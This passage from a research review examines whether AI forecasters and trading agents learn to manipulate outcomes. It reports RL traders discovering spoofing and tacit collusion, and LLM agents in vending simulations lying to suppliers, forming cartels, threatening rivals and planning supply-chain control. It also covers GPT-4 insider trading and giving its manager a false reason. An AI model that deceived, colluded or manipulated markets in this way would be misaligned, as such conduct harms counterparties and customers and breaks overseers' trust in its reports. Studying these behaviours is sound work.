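Hudson starts from a different problem, self-fulfilling forecasts, which a decision maker could avoid by asking what would happen under each possible action. If people react to the forecast only by choosing an action, then fixing the action removes the forecast's influence. Armstrong and O'Rorke's unread-answer oracle does something similar for the single case in which nobody reacts.

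But asking a forecaster to predict the results of several possible actions lets it influence which one is chosen. Hudson imagines an intensive care unit that is deciding whether to give a type of patient extra care. Without the extra care, 90% would die, and with it, 20% would. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.09 if the unit withholds the care and 0.16 if it provides it, because a 90% chance of death is less uncertain than a 20% chance. The forecaster can therefore do better by falsely claiming that 95% would die with extra care, since the unit would then withhold the care and never test the claim.

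Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this if there is one forecaster, the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, and the rule treats all outcomes alike. Earlier proposals each dropped one of these conditions. Some have the decision maker sometimes choose at random, which means occasionally withholding care that works. Others have the forecaster recommend an action and share in the benefit, which requires someone to put a value on every outcome.

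Hudson keeps the other conditions and adds a second forecaster:

1. Two forecasters with the same information each state the probability of death with and without extra care.
2. For each option, the unit goes by the more hopeful of the two forecasts, and it chooses the option that then looks better.
3. The unit observes what happens to the patient and scores both forecasters on the option it chose.
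4. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the other's.

The two forecasters' payments always add up to zero. If both forecasts are honest, each forecaster expects a payment of zero whether or not the patient gets the care, so neither gains by making death more certain.

Suppose both forecasters claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care. The unit withholds it, and each forecaster still earns zero. If one switched to the honest forecast of 20%, the unit would provide the care, and that forecaster would expect to win (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625 from the other. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits is not an equilibrium either. If both claimed that a useless drug would save nearly everyone, one could report the truth and win when the drug failed, because the unit would still rely on the other's claim.

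Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for rejected actions may be somewhat wrong, since nobody scores them. No other kind of symmetric rule guarantees the best choice and honest forecasts for it, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

Two forecasters can still collude. Their combined score is always zero, so a shared lie neither raises nor lowers it. If both want patients to go without care for some reason outside the score, they can both say 95% and lose nothing. The only deterrent is the 0.5625 that each could gain by defecting, which matters little if one firm owns both forecasters, if each cares about the other's score, or if they expect to meet again and can punish a defector. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Alice and Bob can take money from the dealer by colluding,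 whereas Hudson's forecasters can't raise their combined score that way. This is an improvement, but it relies on the score being what each forecaster wants most.

Hudson's proof also assumes that both forecasters know the same things. If one forecasts 60% and the other 40%, the difference between their Brier scores equals the payoff of a bet between them in which the first holds 0.4 of a contract bought at $0.50. The formula for trading profit then gives the first forecaster an expected gain of 0.12 from raising the event's chance by 30 points. If the forecasts agree, there is no bet. When they disagree, the break-even condition for outcome control applies again, at least for a forecaster that can act on the world by means other than its forecast.

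Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training updates directly included the effect of the networks' forecasts on the decision, which made manipulation easy to learn. Networks without a competitor became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. But after early gains, they became less accurate about the actions overall, and their usefulness to the decision maker levelled off. Networks that trained against a copy of themselves kept improving on all three measures. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. In one version, the competing forecasts came from the same network with different parts switched off at random, so they differed slightly. This version reduced manipulation faster than training that ignored the forecasts' influence.

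These experiments gave the forecasters no outside goals, no way to act except by forecasting and no history with each other, so they provide little evidence about collusion. In discussing how to apply the idea to traders, a commenter on the forum post *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* argues that even in a zero-sum betting market, a rich trader that knows something the others don't can gain by steering decisions towards predictable results. The commenter suggests splitting each trader into two with the same knowledge and making their joint earnings zero. This would remove the reward for making events easier to predict, but a trader that wanted a particular outcome for its own sake would still have a reason to bring it about.

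## Whether agents trained only for profit learn to manipulate

Even if a score rewards interference, a trained system may never discover it. Researchers have tested what systems do discover by putting learning programs into simulated markets and rewarding them for profit. Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that are rewarded.

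### A trader that learned to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders intending to cancel them, so that other traders see demand or supply that isn't real. Suppose a trader owns 1,000 shares priced at $10.00 and offers to buy 50,000 more at $9.99. Programs that monitor the exchange's list of waiting orders interpret this as strong demand and raise their bids to $10.10. The trader sells to them, gains $100 and cancels the big order. US law prohibits spoofing, which is a kind of price manipulation.

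Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained an agent to trade in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred of them bid at random around a private valuation, and another five hundred bought or sold when the price strayed from their own valuations. The other ten were fast traders that predicted price moves from the waiting orders. The agent could buy at once, place a waiting order slightly below the market price, cancel its waiting orders, replace them with new ones, sell everything, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, then recorded its profits over ten more.

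Byrd compared this learner with traders that followed fixed rules and with learners under various restraints. Byrd trained a separate neural network to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 actions, then used it to score each trader from 0 to 1.

| Trader | Mean daily profit | Average spoofing rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner unable to place or cancel waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 |
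| Fixed spoofing policy | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learner whose spoof-like actions became less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |
| Learner whose reward shrank when it spoofed | $19,987 | 0.072 |

The unrestricted learner discovered spoofing without being told to look for it, and earned about 150 times as much as the learner that couldn't spoof. The exact multiple means little because it depends on the size of the waiting orders, which Byrd chose. The unrestricted learner averaged $23,644 a day with waiting orders of 750 shares and $120,997 with 1,500 shares. The figure in the table is for 2,500 shares.

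The manipulator also made far less money than it caused others to lose. Multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders in each group shows that the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day in the market with the unrestricted learner. The learner kept less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand ordinary traders. The fast traders had been exploiting the ordinary traders until the learner's false orders confused the fast traders.

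Byrd used the detector to steer two learners away from spoofing. One received its profit multiplied by (1 − the detector's rating), so a gain of $100 on a sequence rated 0.8 counted as $20. The other became less likely to choose an action if adding it to its recent history would raise the rating. Both could still take any action, and both still earned about forty times as much as the honest traders.

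Byrd concludes that the steered learners profited without spoofing, but the fast traders' losses make this less certain. Together, the fast traders still lost roughly $770,000 a day, compared with about $14,000 when the learner couldn't place waiting orders at all. The steered learners may have found a legitimate use for those orders, or a milder deception that the detector missed. The detector's low ratings can't show which, because the same detector was used to train the learners. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector can detect. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes work by Wang and Wellman in which spoofers adapted to escape successively better detectors, although the disguise made their spoofing less effective.

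Two features of the design made spoofing easy to discover. The learner had only six actions, and spoofing needs four of them in order: buy, place a waiting order, sell, cancel. An agent choosing at random would produce that sequence about once in 1,300 attempts. The fast traders also kept relying on the waiting orders however much they lost, whereas a real firm losing that much would change its program or switch it off.

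### How much the designers supplied

Agents in earlier experiments had even less to discover. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represented a growing investment portfolio as a small grid, with an obstacle where a contract was hard to buy. The agent could choose ordinary actions, such as "buy", or manipulative versions that moved the obstacle. Because the manipulative actions were built in, the agent could learn when spoofing was profitable without having to work out how to spoof.

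A 2026 experiment supplied less. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave a neural-network trader no ready-made manipulative action, only a choice of how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps. It had to finish with no shares. In their market an order of *v* shares moves the price by:

θ × |*v*|<sup>δ</sup>, upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale, plus random noise

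θ sets the overall size of the effect. When δ is 0.1, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in one order that pushes it down much less.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a share starts at $10.00 and any order of up to ten shares moves the price by one cent. A trader who buys ten shares one at a time pays $10.00, then $10.01, and so on up to $10.09, for a total of $100.45. She then sells all ten in one order at the new price of $10.10, receiving $101.00. She has made 55 cents without knowing anything about the company. Larger orders also get worse prices. If trading each share costs an extra tenth of a cent for every share in the order, her profit falls by 11 cents to 44 cents.

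After 500 practice rounds, the network had learned to buy throughout the first 20 steps and sell at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a statistical method that was given the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate its parameters from past trades. The network made more money when prices were moderately noisy, but the statistical method did better when prices had very little noise, because it could then estimate the parameters accurately.

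In the noisiest market, no strategy, not even the one the researchers calculated with full knowledge of the market, made a profit they could distinguish from luck over 1,000 test rounds. This noise level was the most realistic, since they based it on Microsoft's shares in April 2018. The network succeeded when volatility was less than a fifth of that level.

There is also some doubt about what the network learned. The paper defines the reward at each step as the price times the number of shares bought, less a trading cost. That formula favours buying even in a market where manipulation is impossible, and Tsaknaki and colleagues connect it with the network's preference for buying first. When they reversed the sign, the network sold first. It then had to reverse its opening trade because it was required to finish with no shares. The network did end up with a profitable manipulation, but the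 experiment is weaker evidence that it learned to manipulate because doing so was profitable.

They also describe a 2020 study by Mizuta that used a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps and varies the best of many candidate strategies. The algorithm discovered a similar scheme, buying to attract traders who follow trends and then selling to them.

### Misleading people with words

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a learning trader affect prices through social media posts as well as trades. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose how many shares to trade and the mood of a post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small Llama 3.2 language model from Meta then wrote a post about the stock in that mood. Other simulated traders read a sample of posts each minute, used another language model to classify them as positive,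 negative or neutral, and bought or sold accordingly. The rest of the market's orders came from real Nasdaq data.

The trader's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, which it learned to raise by adjusting the mood of its posts. It had been much less successful as a forecaster. In earlier tests without posts, it lost money on average on five of nine stocks when it traded later in the day than the period it had trained on.

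In an unusual division of labour, the language model wrote the posts but had no stake in the trades, while the program that profited couldn't write and only adjusted a numerical mood setting. Neither needed to understand that a post was misleading. But Byrd had connected that setting to the feed and supplied readers who traded on whatever they read, so the program only had to find which setting made money.

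*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* cites an experiment by Shearer and colleagues (2022) in which a learner trained for profit came to manipulate a financial benchmark, a reference figure that summarises market conditions. A published benchmark resembles a prediction market's settlement source because other contracts often pay out on it. An agent that held those contracts and moved the benchmark would control the outcome of its bet, like the manipulators of five-minute Bitcoin contracts.

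### Traders that hold back together

The experiments so far each gave one learner a chance to exploit others. A group of learners can also distort prices together without communicating. To see why this would pay, suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $10 is worth $12, and every share they buy raises the price they both pay by one cent. They face these choices:

| What they buy | Price | Profit |
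|---|---|---|
| 50 shares each | $11.00 | $50 each |
| One buys 75, the other 50 | $11.25 | $56.25 and $37.50 |
| About 67 shares each | $11.33 | About $44 each |

The two earn the most together by holding back to 50 shares, but each can earn more by secretly buying extra. If both do so, they end up in the last row and earn less. The price there is also more informative about the share, because it is closer to $12.

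Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a richer version of this problem. In each round, an asset has a random value that only the learning traders know. Noise traders buy or sell at random, a group of long-term investors responds to the price but not to new information, and a dealer sets the price after seeing the total orders. The learning traders see the previous round's value and price, but not one another's trades. They often earned more than they would have under competition, in one of two ways.

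The first is a price-trigger strategy. Each learner trades cautiously as long as the price stays near the level that joint caution would produce. If the price moves much further, they all trade heavily for a while, and everyone's profits fall. A learner that tries to take more than its share therefore loses more from the punishment than it gained. The strategy works only if the random trades are small enough for cheating to show in the price, and if there are enough long-term investors to keep informed orders from moving the price too far, as Dou and colleagues prove for perfectly rational traders.

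Learners can also reach the same result through a flaw in how they learn. The programs use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next round)

The forgetting rate α sets the weight on the latest result, and ρ sets the weight on later profits. Suppose ρ is zero, heavy trading averages $50 a round, and cautious trading averages $40. If α is 0.1 and heavy trading loses $200 in one unlucky round, its estimate falls from $50 to $25. The program then switches to cautious trading, and because it experiments less and less, it may never try heavy trading again and correct the estimate. Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect, because the program keeps using an action whose estimate is too high, and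 ordinary results bring the estimate back down.

Profits from heavy trading vary more, so the learners are more likely to abandon it. When they all do, each earns more than it would under competition, although none is deterring the others from trading heavily. The researchers call the first route "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, reports that learners earn collusive profits by punishing cheating when random trading is low, and by avoiding heavy trading after bad luck when it is high. At levels in between, they don't collude. Both routes make the market less liquid, meaning that it is harder to trade without moving the price, and make prices less informative about what assets are worth. Learners that use the price trigger profit mainly from the long-term investors, while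 those that have wrongly given up heavy trading profit mainly from the noise traders.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion". He asks how there can be a secret agreement when, according to the Wharton paper's abstract, there is no agreement, communication or intent. This matters legally because intent is often relevant, but the noise traders lose money whatever the behaviour is called.

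A more serious limitation is that Dou and colleagues gave every learner the same algorithm with identical settings. They describe the study as a proof of concept, and accept that a trader with a better algorithm could disrupt the collusion that rests on faulty learning. They also let the learners choose how sophisticated their algorithms would be, and found that the learners could all settle on simple ones even though any single learner would have earned more with a better one. This result supports their case, but it comes from the same simulated market.

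Goldstein argues that such results carry over to real markets more readily than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how an algorithm behaves. But an algorithm's behavior does depend on its surroundings, and a real market contains rivals with different programs, people who notice patterns, and conditions that change before a slow-learning algorithm settles on a strategy. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Goldstein said broader research would be needed to judge whether AI helps or hurts prices overall.

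### Adding foresight

The learners in that study react to past results. In a second project, the same researchers gave learners planning modules, which estimate how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also has feedback traders, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. After good news, the planning learners buy heavily, the feedback traders follow, and the price overshoots. The learners then sell to the feedback traders as the price falls.

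This is harder to coordinate than simple restraint because, once the price is far too high, each learner would profit from selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a defector. When feedback trading was strong, the learners still learned rules that kept them coordinated, again without communicating. In Goldstein's charts, learners that merely react did not produce the same rise and fall.

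The result resembles the Bank of England's scenario in which models profit from stress and help to cause it. It is also the best evidence among these simulations that foresight makes manipulation worse, because the researchers built learners that planned ahead and learners that did not, and those that planned destabilised prices more. However, the simulated market offered no way to gain lasting influence over an exchange or protection from being switched off, so the learners planned only their trades.

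### Learners that trade badly together

Other learning traders don't even match ordinary competent trading. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) fitted a simulated market to data on ten large US companies. One, two or five neural-network traders decided how much of their wealth to put into a stock, and the researchers compared them with ideal traders that knew exactly how prices formed.

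A single small trader earned about 3.7% per period, fairly close to the ideal of 4.6%. Five traders with combined wealth equal to 10% of the company's market value lost nearly 2%, whereas the ideal return was 1.2%. The traders correctly bought more when the signals were good and less when their own orders would move the price. But they didn't cut back enough as they grew larger, and they became too bold when they had more competitors.

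The learners made it harder for one another to learn, because each had to experiment, and its experiments moved prices in ways that carried no information about the company. To measure this effect, Gufler and colleagues trained one trader alongside four ideal ones instead of four other learners. When they put it into the same market as before, its returns were 2.8% higher.

Gufler and colleagues' learners tended to trade too much, while those in Dou and colleagues' market traded too little. The results are compatible because Gufler and colleagues deliberately prevented collusion. Their traders saw only information that past trades couldn't affect, so none could detect and punish a rival's cheating. The comparison shows how much the result depends on the study's design. Learning traders may collude, or they may compete so clumsily that they lose money, and neither outcome follows from the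 profit reward alone.

Even clumsy learners made prices somewhat more accurate and the market more liquid, though less than ideal traders would have. This result weakens any general claim that profit-seeking programs damage the markets they trade in.

### Short-sighted programs that change their own inputs

A developer might hope to prevent long-term schemes by rewarding each decision only for its immediate result. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a program changes the data it will later receive, as a recommendation system would if it drove away users who are hard to predict.

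In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round. If each number normally has a variance of 1, honest predictions have a total expected squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number raises its expected error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25.

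A program with ordinary training passed the test. It adjusted each prediction to reduce the current error, and by that measure predicting 0.5 is a mistake. The incentive to cheat was present, but the training method hid it.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning programs. It trains many copies at once, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Many of the resulting programs cheated. Each copy still learned only from its current error, but its earlier predictions could make later ones easier or harder. The selection step compared copies after this had happened, so it favoured those that had made their later predictions easier.

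A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round and raises it in the next, so a program that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate. Some programs learned to cooperate anyway, under population-based training and under some forms of Q-learning.

These experiments support Hudson's point about keeping the forecasters with the best records. A trading firm that rewarded each program only for its current trade, but copied the most profitable programs every month, could favour programs whose trades set up later profits, even though no programmer had asked for a long-term strategy. However, Krueger and colleagues didn't test traders, and they chose very simple problems so that a program would find the hidden advantage if its training allowed it to.

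They also tried to remedy this by constantly moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program stayed to benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the two simple tests but failed in their simulated news recommender. It would also be hard to apply in finance, because it assumes that the copies don't affect one another, and prices in related markets do affect one another.

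### Control of prices that nobody planned

In the argument for danger, an agent understands its own influence and uses it deliberately. In Dou and colleagues' first market, a group of programs kept prices away from what assets were worth, although none of them planned to. Each program updated a table of numbers. The programs that stopped trading heavily after bad luck weren't responding to one another, yet together they took money from other traders as a cartel would.

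A market can suffer some of the effects of control even if no agent in it seeks control. Goldstein concludes that studying each algorithm alone isn't enough, because its behaviour depends on the others it learns alongside. An examiner who tested one of these programs by itself might find only that it trades cautiously. These effects are a reason to worry about weaker systems than those the argument covers. They don't support the claim that a capable agent would gather power, because programs that distort prices by accident have no wider aim that power would serve.

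Nor did any of the simulated markets test whether a learner would change an event outside the market, because none allowed it:

| Simulation | What the learners chose | What lay beyond their control |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd, spoofing | Purchases, sales and waiting orders | Other traders' private valuations |
| Byrd, social media | Trades and the mood of posts | The company's business |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Size of each trade | Random price movements |
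| Dou and colleagues | Size of each order | The asset's value, drawn at random |
| Gufler and colleagues | Share of wealth in one stock | Company characteristics and other investors' tastes |

Control is profitable when *N*Δ > *K*, where Δ is the change a trader can make to an event's probability. In these experiments, Δ is zero. The learners had no way to sabotage a company or bribe a referee, so the experiments can't show whether they would have done so given the chance. The social media experiment comes closest to the outside world, but the posts changed only what other traders believed.

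The simulations are more relevant to contracts that settle on a price, such as the five-minute Bitcoin ones. Trial and error is a slow way to discover opportunities to manipulate other events. Byrd's learner could discover spoofing by chance because its short list of actions included every step and the profit came soon afterwards. A program that had to find out who reads a snow gauge, reach that person and wait weeks for the contract to settle would almost never find the whole sequence by chance. A language model might rely less on chance, because it could have read about snow gauges before it started trading.

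## What language-model agents do when given money and rivals

Unlike the reinforcement-learning traders in those simulations, language models are trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, which could restrain them. Several groups have given such models money and competitors and recorded what they did.

### Three traders with private information

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 small prediction markets in which every trader was a language model. In each market, three models started with £1,000 each and took turns trading a contract on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country would exceed 1 million, and no trader knew all three. Galanis told some traders to maximise their payoff in the current round, and others to maximise their total payoff from that round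 onward. In half of the set-ups, traders could also post public comments. Each trader wrote a justification for every trade, which only that trader could read later.

In 99% of markets, the traders on average held information back, which Galanis measured by comparing the lengths of their private and public messages. A trader that explained itself at length in private and then posted one honest sentence would count as holding back, so the result doesn't necessarily indicate cunning.

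The traders' secrecy would be better evidence of a profit motive if it appeared only when it was profitable. A trader told to care only about the current round gains nothing from silence, because its comment goes out at the same time as its trade. Yet traders given that instruction held back as much as those told to think about later rounds. The study found stronger signs of deception in a further 1,728 markets, where a second AI judged how much each comment revealed about what the trader knew. Galanis told the traders in these markets which conditions had affected accuracy and profits in the first batch, and they deceived one another more.

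The traders were poor at timing their secrecy. A trader can profit from hiding its information until its last trade, when it has nothing left to gain by hiding it. In nine-round markets, the traders revealed more in rounds 3 and 6, as if the game were about to end, and went back to concealing after each. In six-round markets, the first two traders made their last trades in rounds 4 and 5 but revealed no more then than before. Galanis concludes that the models were matching patterns and could not plan ahead.

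They also struggled to work out what others knew. In the hardest markets, each trader knew two of the three facts, each was missing a different one, and the contract paid only if exactly two of the answers were yes. In truth all three were yes, so the contract was worthless. Call the facts A, B and C, and suppose the price starts at 0.5. The first trader doesn't know A. It sees two yeses, so everything depends on A, and it has no reason to move the price. The second trader doesn't know B and leaves the price alone too. But the third, which doesn't know C, can now work it out:

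1. If B and C had both been no, the first trader would have known that the contract was worthless and sold it. So at least one of them is yes.
2. If C had been no, the second trader would therefore have known that B was yes. It also knew A, so it would have moved the price to 0 or 1.
3. The second trader left the price at 0.5, so C is yes. The third trader, which knows that A and B are yes as well, should sell until the price is close to zero.

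The median market gave the right answer a probability of 0.5 in this version, no better than chance, and almost 1 in the two easiest versions. People do similarly badly on such puzzles, and most manage no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

No trader could control an outcome in these markets, because Galanis had fixed the facts before trading began. But a trader that planned to control an outcome would need the same skills, since it would have to buy before interfering, keep quiet until the contract settled, and guess what others would conclude from its orders. On this evidence, the models had something like an inclination to conceal, but they lacked the skill to profit from it.

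Most of the models in the earlier markets were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they failed about as often as the weaker models, but their prices tended to stay near 0.5, whereas the weaker models had been confidently wrong.

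### A year with a vending machine

One of those models, Opus 4.6, had already pursued profit for much longer than nine rounds in *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. Each model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, exchanging 3,000 to 6,000 messages in all. Some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat it. The run ends if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

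Andon Labs tells the model that its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and adds, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". This is close to an order to make money by any means. Lying under such an order is weaker evidence of a model's habits than lying after a plain request to run a vending machine well.

Opus 4.6 took this instruction seriously. According to the website Claude World, it told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was also buying from other suppliers. The claim got it a 40% discount. It also listed not paying refunds among the year's successes because this had saved it hundreds of dollars.

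Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the same test on three later models, each of which ran the business six times. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The second supplier matched the false price.

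If the false quote saved 35 cents on each of 1,000 sodas, it saved $350 for a business that started with $500. Lying can be profitable in this simulation, but the models that lied didn't earn the most.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
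| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The most profitable model never lied, and neither did the least profitable of these eight. The best performers tended to work steadily all year and to find low prices by bargaining persistently or switching suppliers, all of which an agent can do honestly. This is some evidence against the premise that, beyond some point, influence earns more than skill, at least for models as skilled as these. It isn't conclusive, because nobody knows what GPT-6 Astra would have earned if it had also lied.

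### Cartels among the machines

Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' vending machines at the same location. The models can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately. In the July 2026 round that TechFeed describes, the models knew their competitors were AIs, but human names hid which model ran each machine.

Customers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest drink, so competitors can undercut one another until their profits are close to zero. An agreement to keep prices up raises all their profits at the customers' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, turned down such agreements on ethical grounds. Opus 4.6 organised one and raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that Opus 4.6 also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied it months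 later, and sold sweets at a large markup to competitors that had no other options.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how a model two releases later approached the same choice. Opus 4.8 had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour and considered whether anyone might use such a tool against a cartel. It concluded that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It threatened another competitor with a price war for undercutting the agreed price, the kind of punishment that held prices in place among Dou and colleagues' simulated traders. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, its reasoning mentioned the risk of punishment more than the ethics.

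In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Fable 5 proposed cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to competitors, which accounts for only part of the difference.

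One of Fable 5's plans was closer to the feared power-seeking than price-fixing is. It considered supplying a competitor with stock to create "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and then dictating his prices. Control over the competitor was an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, since it would have been useful for many later sales. But the plan extended only to one vending business in a game about vending businesses. Such scheming also didn't win Fable 5 the game, as it finished behind both competitors.

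All this conduct influences suppliers, customers and competitors, whose decisions determine how much money the business makes. It is therefore closer to changing the event than to tampering with the settlement source, which here would mean altering the recorded bank balance. The comparison is loose because running a business always involves influencing the result. For example, nobody would object to a shopkeeper increasing her year-end balance by finding a cheaper supplier.

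### Differences from one model to the next

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5, which Andon Labs tested in September 2026, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either in the four games they played against each other and Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, and it sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

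That note helps show whether misconduct is occasional or systematic. A model's notes preserve its decisions after it can no longer see the earlier conversation, so a policy in the notes can turn one opportunistic act into a habit. Collusion in all six games also suggests a habit. The games establish systematic collusion in one simulated trade, under an instruction that invites it, but they don't show that Opus 5 would look for ways to rig a prediction market.

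The instruction to make money can't explain why GPT-6 Astra told the truth and GPT-6 Sol didn't. The difference has to come from how developers trained the models, or from chance. Several models turned down profitable misconduct, which gives some support to Thorstad's expectation that trained systems will have scruples. But the scruples were inconsistent. Fable 5 lied and colluded, yet refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone would detect an act than on how much harm it does. If so, that would be a problem in markets, where manipulation can be very hard to tell from ordinary trading.

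A developer's overall safety figures may not reveal such patterns. TechFeed reports that Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, days before the press covered the model's conduct in the Arena. Both findings could be correct, because a rate averaged over many situations can fall while behaviour in one competitive situation stays bad. A firm that wants an agent to trade for it cares mostly about that situation.

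Another problem is that the models often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Knowing this can also make a model more careful, as when Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the designers might have programmed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) rightly warns that the result doesn't prove how the model would behave in a live business.

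Live businesses have so far been harder for AI agents to run than simulated ones. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let Claude manage a vending kiosk with $1,000, and it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses on its page made between zero and four sales each and lost between $18 and $503. Real suppliers may also be less willing than simulated ones to match a price they haven't seen in writing.

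### Earlier tests with GPT-4

Researchers had found both collusion and concealment in older models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents could see past prices but couldn't talk to one another, and nobody told them to collude. They settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions changed how far above. The Arena adds open negotiation by email, which leaves a regulator a written record of what the models agreed to do, and so much more evidence than when agents keep prices high without communicating.

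In 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran the best-known experiment on trading. GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm and received a tip about an unannounced merger. Its manager had made clear that the firm didn't allow insider trading. In most runs GPT-4 bought the shares anyway, and it usually gave the manager a false reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to break the rule or lie.

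Insider trading isn't outcome control, because the trader profits from knowing about the merger without causing it. The test is still informative because its instructions were much more like those of an ordinary job than Vending-Bench's were. The pressure came from the situation, since the firm needed a good trade and few were available.

Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) later put that kind of pressure on agents that run whole companies. In *Claude Coke*, they simulated an economy of small AI-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt because of coordination failures. They report that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent uses and how often, and that the tools that could help it recover were often harmful, such as those for dealing on the dark web. The researchers did 58 runs and also tested 16 newer models. A trading agent often faces the same pressure. One that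 has lost half its capital and has to make it back by the end of the year has more reason to gamble on a rigged bet than one that is already ahead.

### How much the instructions matter

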